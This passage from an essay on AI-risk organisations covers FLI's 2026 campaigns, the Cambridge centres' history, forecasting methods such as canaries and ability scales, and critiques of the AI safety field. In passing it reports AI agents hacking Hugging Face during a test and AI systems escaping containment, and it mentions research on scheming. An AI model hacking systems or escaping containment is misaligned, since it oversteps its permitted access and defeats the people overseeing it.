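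FLI hopes that low grades will embarrass companies into improving. Tegmark told Axios that the index was already affecting discussions inside them. He noted that five of the nine had answered the questionnaire, whereas companies had shown almost no interest at first. But answering a questionnaire is weak evidence of safer behaviour, and the four companies weakened their pledges while FLI was grading them.

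### The campaigns of 2026

Until recently, FLI mostly addressed researchers, companies and officials. In February 2026 it began addressing voters through *Protect What's Human*, an advertising campaign costing up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. One advertisement is about whether the next generation will grow up with human friends, teachers and first dates (Combs, 2026, *'Protect what's human'*). Another includes the line "our hands built America". Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, supports the campaign.

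In March FLI and a coalition of other groups published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its 33 principles would rule out legal personhood for AI, require labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and make executives criminally liable for some serious harms. Trade unions, evangelical leaders and progressive campaigners supported it, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a prominent critic of the power of large technology companies, also supported it. Many of the principles deal with the present harms that critics in 2023 accused FLI of neglecting.

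In a poll about the principles, 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. But the question didn't mention any tradeoffs, so people who agreed may still disagree about whether to give up better medicines, or a lead over China, to make control more certain.

FLI brought many of its allies together in Washington on 15 September for the Pro-Human Assembly. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a complete ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Bannon was also on the programme. Two neighbouring Texas congressmen, the Democrat Greg Casar and the Republican Chip Roy, both spoke. Casar wanted to ban AI that people can't control, while Roy talked mostly about jobs and the dignity of work. They agreed that AI needs restraint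 but not on what it threatens. This makes the coalition broad, but may lead to disagreement when it has to choose between particular laws.

President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI that week as part of a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", as The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026) reported. Days earlier, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI had publicly supported slowing down. Neil Chilson, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, suggested that such companies wanted rules that would shut out competitors, as the telephone company AT&T had in 1913. That suspicion is reasonable when a company asks for regulation, but it applies less to FLI, which takes no money from AI companies and wants to stop the leading ones from building their main product.

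Nine days after the assembly, FLI went further. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, urged every country to adopt four measures immediately:

- licences that require companies to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable, both before they develop it and before they release it
- liability for companies, and criminal liability for their executives, when AI causes significant harm
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself
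- exclusion from the market for companies that don't meet basic safety requirements

The licensing rule would be the hardest to satisfy. Developers often can't predict a model's abilities before they train it, so a strict regulator could refuse nearly every application for a frontier system. Aguirre might welcome that result, but the policy would be very expensive, and the home-insurance argument that FLI used in 2015 is not enough to justify it. Aguirre relied instead on recent events, saying that AI systems were already escaping containment and committing crimes. That summer, AI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. Such incidents are good evidence that companies' current safeguards are inadequate, but weaker evidence that a system able to threaten humanity is close.

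After the November midterm elections, Kleinman (2026), FLI's head of American policy, wrote in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning" and that voters had embraced candidates who promised to regulate AI. Kleinman named no candidates and cited no results. Voters choose candidates for many reasons, and a campaign that spent millions of dollars on this issue is not a neutral judge of how much it mattered.

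## The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), in Cambridge, study different kinds of intelligence, the effects AI already has, and the stories people tell about it. They have spent little effort on estimating when advanced AI will arrive, but some have worked on two forecasting problems that don't require a date: which advances would give warning of larger ones, and whether a system will succeed at a task nobody has tried it on. The centre grew out of an older Cambridge group with a narrower subject, human extinction.

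### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The philosopher Huw Price became interested in AI after a chance meeting with Jaan Tallinn, who later helped start the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn told him that, on bad days, he thought an accident with AI was a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer. Price introduced Tallinn to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had written about the dangers of the present century, and in 2012 the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

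Price told the University of Cambridge that nobody could predict with certainty what artificial general intelligence would bring, and that this was the reason to study it. He acknowledged that the subject sounded like science fiction, but thought any real risk would be greater if serious researchers stayed away for that reason.

The founders announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk before it had premises or long-term funding. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a gift from Tallinn paid for lectures, workshops and the time staff spent applying for grants. It also paid the Future of Humanity Institute for part of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's time so that he could manage the new centre. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, nearly three years after the announcement, according to the centre's *About us*.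 The team later grew to fourteen.

Much of CSER's money has come from separate grants. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported a project on extreme technological risk, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Huw Price*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. In summer 2026, CSER's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* advertised a post on environmental risks, funded by the Grantham Foundation until September 2028. Such grants make it hard to keep a team together and favour subjects that donors already care about.

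### A ten-year grant and what came after it

The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, held a competition for "bold, disruptive thinking" and chose four new research centres, including CFI, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*. Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's executive director, had developed the proposal with colleagues there and at Cambridge's humanities research centre. In December 2015 the trust awarded £10 million over ten years for a separate centre that would work closely with CSER, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015).

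In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015), Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that ten years of funding would let talented people make lasting careers in the field, and expected it to create about ten postdoctoral posts. Price would lead the centre with Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine learning researcher. Nick Bostrom would lead the work at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), Bostrom expected the money to help the Future of Humanity Institute expand too.

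CFI opened in October 2016. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* describes ten projects, most of them shared between institutions. Some were technical, such as making AI reliably follow human values, and others dealt with democracy or the stories people tell about machines. The grant was £1 million a year, or about £100,000 per project if divided equally, enough for one or two researchers.

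In November 2023 Cambridge put CFI, CSER and the more technical Centre for Human-Inspired AI into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, within its School of Arts and Humanities. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* presented the institute as a way to bring people who build AI together with people who study its effects. CFI's Oxford partner closed in 2024, and Cambridge now names only Imperial and Berkeley as CFI's outside branches.

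The centre's first ten years ended in October 2026. CFI now gets its funding from a mixture of teaching, project grants and gifts. It runs a part-time master's course in AI ethics and society and a full-time one in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. The Institute for Technology and Humanity has appointed two assistant professors at the centre, one in ethical design and one in the social science of AI. *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, published by the University of Cambridge, asks for donations and partnerships with companies. Teaching posts can give researchers more security than short grants, but they take time away from research. Money from AI companies would create a conflict of interest whenever the centre studied those companies' products.

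Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, is now CFI's executive director, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. The philosopher Stephen Cave is its academic director and co-directs the wider institute with Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing. Ó hÉigeartaigh has moved to CFI as an associate director, and Sonja Amadae directs CSER. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* lists 53 staff across the three centres, about half of them academics.

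### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

The 2015 announcement made the long-term safety of AI central to CFI's work but also included present problems such as autonomous weapons. Many people in AI policy treat these as separate fields, with "near-term" work on problems like biased hiring software and "long-term" work on problems like losing control of a superintelligence.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl of Oxford and Jess Whittlestone of CFI argued that the division between near-term and long-term concerns mixes up four questions: whether the technology exists yet, when its effects will occur, how certain they are, and how extreme they would be. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. Mass surveillance, for example, counts as a near-term problem because it uses AI that already exists, but it could help a dictatorship survive for generations.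 If a ministry has one fund for current harms and another for superintelligence, a study of that danger may not qualify for either.

The labels also depend on forecasts, so people who disagree about timelines will disagree about what belongs in each category. For example, superintelligence is a near-term problem to someone who expects it in 2028 but not to someone who expects it in 2090.

*Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues for an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy. A legal scholar coined the term for cases where people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, two people can vote for a law that lets outside experts inspect AI models, one because the models might discriminate and the other because they might deceive their developers.

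The agreement gets harder to maintain once the inspectors start work. If there are only ten of them, how many should look for discrimination and how many for deception depends on how likely and serious each problem is. The labels also reflect a difference in evidence. Researchers can compare the people whom hiring software accepted and rejected, but they can't yet observe a superintelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone preserve that difference in their four questions without assuming that every uncertain problem is distant.

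### Canaries for advanced AI

*Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, and Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, proposed looking for early warning signs in AI research. The title refers to the canaries that coal miners used to take underground because poisonous gas affected the birds before it affected people.

They wanted to find advances that would make several others possible. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure. Organisers first choose an outcome they want warning of and ask experts which milestones lie on the way to it. The experts then draw a causal map together, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would help bring about the second. The canaries are the milestones that underpin several others.

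Here is a small invented map for an AI that could run a company's office without help:

| Milestone | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|
| Remembers events reliably for months | Keeps promises to clients; learns from its own mistakes; manages a year-long project |
| Learns from its own mistakes | Manages a year-long project |
| Notices when information is missing | Keeps accurate accounts |
| Reads untidy invoices | Keeps accurate accounts |

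Reliable memory is the canary because it has three outgoing arrows and no other milestone has more than one. If a company announced a system with reliable memory, the office's staff would have reason to expect several other changes soon, whereas better invoice reading would affect only the accounts.

The map shows people what to watch and which milestone should prompt them to act, though it doesn't show when anyone will solve the memory problem. Some AI companies take a similar approach when they promise to add safeguards once a model passes a certain test. Cremer and Whittlestone also saw the method as a way to make decisions about AI more democratic. Engineers may know best which milestones depend on which, but they have no special authority to decide which outcomes the public should want to be warned about.

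They illustrated the method with the harms of language models and progress towards high-level machine intelligence. Their candidate canaries for high-level machine intelligence included flexible memory and "symbol-like representations", which would let a system store abstract concepts and combine them in new ways.

The memory canary has had a mixed record. Long-term memory was still among GPT-5's worst weaknesses in 2025, and a year later AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone watching only for better memory would have had no warning of one of the most important results in the history of AI. But the canary was meant to warn of high-level machine intelligence, which has not arrived either, perhaps partly because of poor memory.

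The other candidate canary, symbol-like representations, has a more basic problem. Language models gradually became better at handling abstract concepts, so they didn't acquire such representations on any particular day. A useful canary needs a test and a passing score, or observers will argue about whether AI has reached the milestone.

Experts also draw the map's arrows according to their own theories of intelligence. When companies trained larger models on more data, many abilities that researchers had treated as separate steps improved together. A map based on separate inventions would not have shown this. Asking more experts helps only if some of them hold different theories.

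Even a correct map may give too little warning. If reliable memory arrives in March and an AI that can run the office follows in June, the staff have three months to prepare. To predict how long the staff would have, the experts would also need to estimate the time between milestones, which brings back part of the timing problem the method was supposed to avoid.

### Predicting success on a new task

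Forecasters often can't predict what an AI system will do next week, let alone in ten years. A model may solve a very hard mathematical problem and then get simple arithmetic wrong. Its average benchmark score doesn't help much, because a score of 80% gives every question the same predicted chance of success, regardless of difficulty.

José Hernández-Orallo, who works at CFI and in Valencia, has long argued for AI whose successes and failures people can anticipate before they use it, which he and Lexin Zhou call predictable AI. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tries to achieve this by rating tasks and systems on the same scales.

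#### Rating the tasks

They wrote 18 scales to measure what a task demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, meaning the task makes no such demand, to 5 or more, with descriptions and examples for every level.

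In one familiar puzzle, a girl called Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes away, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. Correctly predicting where Sally will look requires understanding that she holds a false belief. The puzzle may rate 4 for understanding minds but 0 for reasoning about quantities.

Zhou and colleagues took 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had the language model GPT-4o rate each one on all 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and discussed their differences until they agreed. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs well, with an average agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Each question also got a nineteenth score for how hard its answer was to guess. A multiple-choice question with four options gets 75%, because a random guess fails three times in four.

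The ratings showed that many benchmarks don't measure what their designers intended. A Chinese civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required a good deal of most other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time contained almost nothing difficult, so a high score revealed little.

#### Rating the systems

Next, 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek answered all the questions. For each model and each scale, Zhou and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers at each level of demand. The curve resembles the one behind METR's time horizons, with a task's demand in place of its length:

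p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand, a is the model's ability (the demand at which it succeeds half the time) and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get harder.

Meta's largest Llama model had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. If k were 1, it would succeed on about 79% of questions at level 3 and 33% at level 5. To keep other difficulties from distorting the curve, the researchers used only questions on which no other demand exceeded the one being measured. That left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions for this scale.

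An ability score has an advantage over an average mark because it does not depend on how many questions there are at each level. The model answered 62% of those 3,785 questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would lower its average to below 40%, although the model would be the same. Its ability would still be 4.3, because the curve depends on the success rate at each level.

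Suppose a system has abilities of 4.5 for logic, 4 for natural science and 2 for understanding minds. It should easily solve a puzzle that demands 3 for logic and 1 for science. It will probably fail at advising on a family quarrel that demands 4 for understanding minds, because its ability there is only 2.

#### How accurate were the predictions?

The researchers trained a separate statistical model for each AI system. Each model used a question's 19 numbers to estimate the chance that the system would answer it correctly. They compared these models with two predictors that used the question's wording instead. One was a small Llama model they had trained for the purpose, and the other used a standard way of turning words into numbers.

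They measured how well each predictor separated successes from failures. Take one question the system got right and one it got wrong. The measure is how often the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. These are averages over the 15 systems, with more weight on the stronger ones:

| What the predictor had not seen before | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word numbers |
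|---|---|---|---|
| The particular questions | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| The whole task | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| The whole benchmark | About 0.75 | Much lower | Much lower |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings did no better than the trained Llama. But once the questions had been rated, training the predictor for one system took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a specialised chip for Llama. The ratings were most useful on unfamiliar tasks, where the patterns of wording that the other predictors had learned no longer helped.

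A result of 0.75 means that, given one success and one failure, the predictor still ranks them in the wrong order one time in four. That error rate is too high for deciding whether to trust an AI with a single dangerous job. The predicted probabilities were much more accurate when averaged over many questions. On new benchmarks, the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates was about four percentage points, so a company could estimate quite well how many of 1,000 new questions a system would get right, though not which ones.

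GPT-4o was the most predictable system on familiar tasks, at 0.88. It had also rated the questions, and its ratings might have reflected how hard they were for GPT-4o in particular. Any advantage from this was probably small, since the largest Llama model scored 0.87.

#### From today's systems to future ones

The method predicts how an existing system will do on a new task, but not what next year's system will be able to do, because someone has to test a system before rating its abilities. Forecasters could rate each new generation and extend the trends, as METR does with time horizons. Eighteen trends would show differences that a single trend hides, such as mathematical reasoning improving much faster than spatial reasoning.

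They would need harder questions first. OpenAI's o1, one of the 15 systems, already answered 84% correctly, and the best models often succeeded even at level 5. Although the scales have no upper limit, the questions only reach a certain difficulty, so this set would do little to distinguish between the leading models of late 2026.

The scales also leave out abilities that matter at work. The first version covers only text, and none of the 18 scales measures whether a system remembers what a client agreed to a month earlier. A system could therefore have an excellent profile and still make basic errors at work, such as repeatedly double-booking rooms. Zhou and colleagues expect later versions to include AI agents and tasks that use images. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose a small set of benchmark questions, so that developers can test models more cheaply.

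### When a forecast changes what happens

Forecasts about AI can affect the people who decide what to build, which is one reason CFI studies what people believe about AI as well as the technology. Its Global AI Narratives project examines how different cultures imagine intelligent machines. The Cambridge Faculty of English announced a large Templeton grant for the project.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this concern to politics in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). Politicians and commentators had begun to describe AI as a race between countries, especially the United States and China. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such talk could do harm even if no race was under way, because it makes rivals more suspicious and cooperation on safety harder. If rivals respond by racing, developers have a reason to cut corners on safety, and a country or company that wins may gain far too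 much power. The two wanted leaders to describe AI instead as a shared project that could benefit everyone.

The first of these dangers has a Cold War precedent. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in its favour. The warnings helped justify an American build-up, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to build more missiles.

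A forecast that influences its own outcome is almost impossible to score fairly. Suppose two governments would each start a crash AI programme if they thought the other was at least 30% likely to start one. If a respected analyst puts the chance of a race at 90%, both governments start, and the analyst gets a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect. If the analyst says 5%, neither starts, and the score is 0.0025. Both forecasts look excellent afterwards, even though the first one caused a race.

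Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. If a warning about AI-designed viruses persuades governments to pay for better defences and no epidemic follows, the warning will look like a false alarm. The AI Futures Project partly avoids this problem in its recent timelines by assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The timelines could still speed up development if companies or governments took them as a reason to hurry.

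The effect of race talk is hard to judge, because companies would compete for customers and investors even if nobody used the word "race", and governments had military reasons to want AI before 2018. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made an argument about its effects but did not measure them. Avoiding talk of a race has dangers too, because if Chinese developers really are only months behind American ones, anyone planning a pause or a treaty needs to know it.

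A forecaster can reduce the harm by describing what each side would do under different conditions. Saying that China is more likely to race if the United States refuses to negotiate gives Americans a reason to try negotiating, whereas saying only that China will race encourages them to race first. The conditional forecast is also more useful to a government, though such forecasts are among the hardest to check.

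### What the breadth gained and cost

The ability scales show what a centre with broad interests can produce. Their structure comes from research on human and animal minds, their curves from educational testing and their methods of prediction from machine learning. The 25 people who developed them included psychologists, computer scientists and a researcher from an American company that sets university entrance tests. A group that studied only extreme risks might never have brought these people together.

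But only about a quarter of the 25 listed CFI as an affiliation, so the centre can claim only part of the credit. CFI had roughly £1 million a year for subjects as different as automated warfare, consciousness and feminist approaches to AI, so it could seldom put many people on one problem. It has produced good papers on many questions about the future of AI, but no central result comparable to a long-running survey or a measured trend.

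The lack of dates is also a drawback. Cave said in 2023 that without some sense of how AI might work in five or ten years, governments would risk regulating "redundant technology". CFI's methods can help governments choose which abilities to monitor and judge what current systems can do, but not estimate how likely a ten-year safety programme is to finish in time.

CFI could supply part of what is missing without predicting a single arrival date for AGI. Experts who draw a map of canaries could choose a test for each milestone, perhaps a score on one of the ability scales, and give a probability of reaching it for each of the next few years. Some of those forecasts would resolve soon enough to show whose judgement deserved more weight, and if a milestone arrived early, the experts would have reason to revise the rest of the map.

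## How the three institutes compare, and what critics say of them

The three institutes shared many worries, friends and donors. They differed mainly in who paid them, what they produced and who could overrule them.

| | Future of Humanity Institute (2005–2024) | Future of Life Institute (since 2014) | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (since 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Research group in a university faculty | Independent American nonprofit | University research centre |
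| Host | Oxford's philosophy faculty | None | Cambridge, since 2023 through its Institute for Technology and Humanity |
| First large sum | Part of James Martin's gift to Oxford, for three years | Elon Musk's $10 million pledge | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, for ten years |
| Main funders | Oxford Martin School, then Open Philanthropy | Vitalik Buterin | Leverhulme Trust, then teaching, project grants and gifts |
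| Size | About 40 staff at its peak | More than 35 full-time staff | One of three centres with 53 staff between them |
| Main product | Concepts, papers and books | Open letters, campaigns, grants and company grades | Papers on AI's effects and on how to test it |
| Use of forecasts | Surveyed researchers, but built its main arguments to hold at any date | Treats uncertainty about dates as a reason for precautions | Looks for warning signs, mostly without dates |
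| Who can close or redirect it | The faculty, which closed it | Its five directors | The university, and whoever pays for the next project |

### What each structure allowed

People take strange ideas more seriously when they come from a famous university. Sandberg lists eight people from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) whom the British Parliament invited to speak, and Bostrom addressed a United Nations meeting in 2015. A few philosophers without a famous university behind them would have struggled to get those invitations.

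The university also decided whom FHI could hire. Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to appoint a senior person whose subject belonged to another faculty, which was a serious handicap for an institute that wanted to combine subjects. Rules that favoured conventional academic careers stopped FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups. From 2022, FHI could not update its website.

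Sandberg concluded that long-term money with few conditions is worth more than a large sum. FHI's £13.3 million grant supports this, since much of it remained unspent. The Leverhulme Centre (CFI) had the ten years of security that Sandberg recommends, but once a fixed grant ends, a centre has to do whatever work it can get funded.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has the most freedom of the three. Most campaign groups have to persuade their donors again every year, but FLI can live off its endowment. It needed nobody's permission to go from funding research in 2015 to demanding a ban on superintelligence ten years later. This also means that hardly anyone outside can stop its directors if they are wrong. Sandberg saw one consolation in FHI's closure, because some organisations outlive their purpose and use up resources that others need. FLI is at greater risk of this because its money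 is guaranteed.

### Shared people, money and evidence

Jaan Tallinn co-founded both FLI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Musk, whose donation FLI distributed, advised CSER. Bostrom ran FHI and led CFI's Oxford branch. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh managed FHI, then ran CSER, where he developed the proposal for CFI. He announced that CFI would build on the research agenda from FLI's Puerto Rico conference. FLI's grants paid for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI strategy.

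These links affect how much the institutes' agreement is worth as evidence. Suppose a claim seems as likely to be true as false, and a careful institute would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. One endorsement raises the probability that the claim is true to 67%, and three independent endorsements raise it to 89%. But if the second and third institutes endorse the claim only because they trust the first, the probability stays at 67%.

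The early evidence on timelines circulated among a small group of connected organizations. At its Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, FHI gave participants an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* and collected the 35 answers to its first survey on human-level AI. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* later relied on Müller and Bostrom's survey for the timing of advanced AI and discussed Bostrom's book as a detailed account of the danger. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, then became FHI's most important funder. Its grants show that FHI had persuaded it, but they aren't independent evidence that FHI was right.

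Thousands of researchers with no connection to FHI have answered the later surveys, and their median estimate of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. People inside the network also disagreed about important things. Drexler rejected Bostrom's picture of a single superintelligent agent while working at the same institute. But nearly all of them believed the subject was worth a career, and people who thought it was nonsense seldom applied for the jobs.

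### Whose idea of catastrophe?

Two insiders, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER, made the best-known criticism of the field's assumptions. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not fit for purpose and might even increase harm.

They mainly criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach". As Cremer and Kemp explain in their 2024 version, this approach defines existential risk by the loss of an enormous amount of future value, rather than by human extinction itself. The definition relies on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist views, which most people don't hold. If ten billion people lived well for a million years but never developed advanced technology, many people would call that a success, but under this definition it could count as an existential catastrophe.

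The usual reply is that nobody needs these views to worry about extinction. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is terrible even if future generations count for nothing. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the whole subject depends on longtermism, but the assumptions still affect priorities. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes:

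- The first removes a 0.1% chance of extinction, and so prevents 8 million expected deaths.
- The second removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people but leave the rest able to recover, and so prevents 10 million.

Someone who counts only people alive today should choose the second, while someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live should choose the first by a huge margin. Philosophers at three or four institutes have no special right to decide for everybody else how much weight to give possible future people.

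Cremer and Kemp also objected that the approach suits the interests of elites who contribute to the risks. Disagreeing with a field's few big donors is hard when they pay for most of its jobs. Open Philanthropy tried to encourage disagreement in 2023 by offering prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. A reader commenting on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* asked whether any essay had changed a judge's mind.

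### A closed research culture

Another criticism concerns how the field decides what is true. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

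Forecasting can help keep such a community closed. A student who expects AGI within two years has a reason to skip a doctorate, join a safety organisation and publish on a forum instead of in a journal. The student then spends most days with other people who expect AGI soon, and hears few reasons to doubt it.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how close the AI safety community is. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and has also spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups preparing for transformative AI. Researchers, funders and company staff often share offices, friends and homes. The article quotes a group of scientists who compared research on "scheming" AI, meaning AI that secretly pursues its own goals, with studies of ape language from fifty years ago. They warned that in both cases a small group of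 enthusiasts may read too much into what they see.

Defenders say that ordinary academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Forecasting research gives this defence some support, because people in the same community caught Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet error, which a journal had missed, and the expert panel's misreported probabilities.

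Those were mistakes in reading data, though, and anyone with the spreadsheet could have found them. A community is much less likely to notice an assumption that all its members share.

The critics also work mostly with one another. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and on AI ethics, the field that studies problems such as bias and unaccountable decisions. They found that 83% of collaborations were between people in the same field. Measured separately, the share was 74% for safety researchers and 68% for ethics researchers. About 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two fields, so a few people changing jobs could nearly cut the fields off from each other.

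### The argument from eugenics

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres go further and criticise where the ideas came from. Their 2024 paper traces the ambition to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, introduces the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other eugenicist prejudices survive in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to avoid responsibility for harm. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test, instead of one system meant to do everything.

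Some evidence supports the connection. FHI's first big project was about enhancing human abilities, and Bostrom's 1996 email made a racist claim about intelligence. But an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial discrimination. The lineage also can't explain why trade unions and evangelical churches, which have little to do with any of the seven movements, joined FLI's campaign.

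The history is more useful as a reason to check for particular blind spots. A group that values intelligence above most other things might easily overlook harms to people it doesn't think about, and researchers can test whether it does.

### Do warnings about the future hide present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* is partly a reply to that editorial. Some of the people warning of doomsday had invited the editorial's criticism. Max Tegmark of FLI said in an interview that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

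The charge is partly about cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps and finds several doubtful. For instance, critics say that talk of extinction creates hype and attracts investment, but the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second of the three experiments, however, people who had read about extinction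 rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this result.

Reading five headlines is very little exposure, and the participants weren't dividing up a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

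#### What researchers publish

A better test for institutions is what scientists work on. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, or from about 5% of the total to 6%. The boom in safety research clearly didn't drive out ethics research, though nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without it.

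Most of the new safety papers weren't about the end of the world either. Nearly three quarters dealt with how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about keeping AI under control, scheming by AI systems, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons.

Silva's evidence on who gets left out is more worrying. Only 8 of the safety papers mentioned race in their titles or abstracts, and none named Black communities. This is partly because Silva usually counted social bias in language models as ethics rather than safety. But some of the missing research is about safety measures. Several studies, all counted as ethics papers, found that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. An engineer who reads only safety research could therefore build such a filter without learning of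 this well-known flaw.

Company policy shows the same pattern. Silva points out that most AI companies' safety frameworks require action when a model could help with weapons, hacking or escaping control, but not when it discriminates. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. The companies could answer that discrimination is already illegal in many settings, while few laws cover a model that helps someone make a virus.

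Elsewhere, attention has moved towards present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists concentrate on concrete social problems such as misinformation and misuse. *From paperclips to bombs* reports that even the safety community's online discussions shifted towards tangible risks after ChatGPT appeared.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns money. A grant for research on superintelligence takes nothing from research on biased hiring software if the donor would otherwise have bought malaria nets, but the two subjects compete directly when a computer science department has one post to fill or a parliament has time for one AI bill. No study has yet measured how often each of these happens.

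### The warnings and the founding of OpenAI

Critics also accuse people who warned about superintelligence of helping to start the race to build it. There is good documentary evidence for this in the case of OpenAI.

In early 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, published *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. He thought it was hard to have a strong opinion on whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away.

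On 25 May Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In June Altman added that safety should be a "first-class requirement". *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, published by Tech Emails, shows that he also suggested holding back a letter calling for regulation until the new laboratory was under way.

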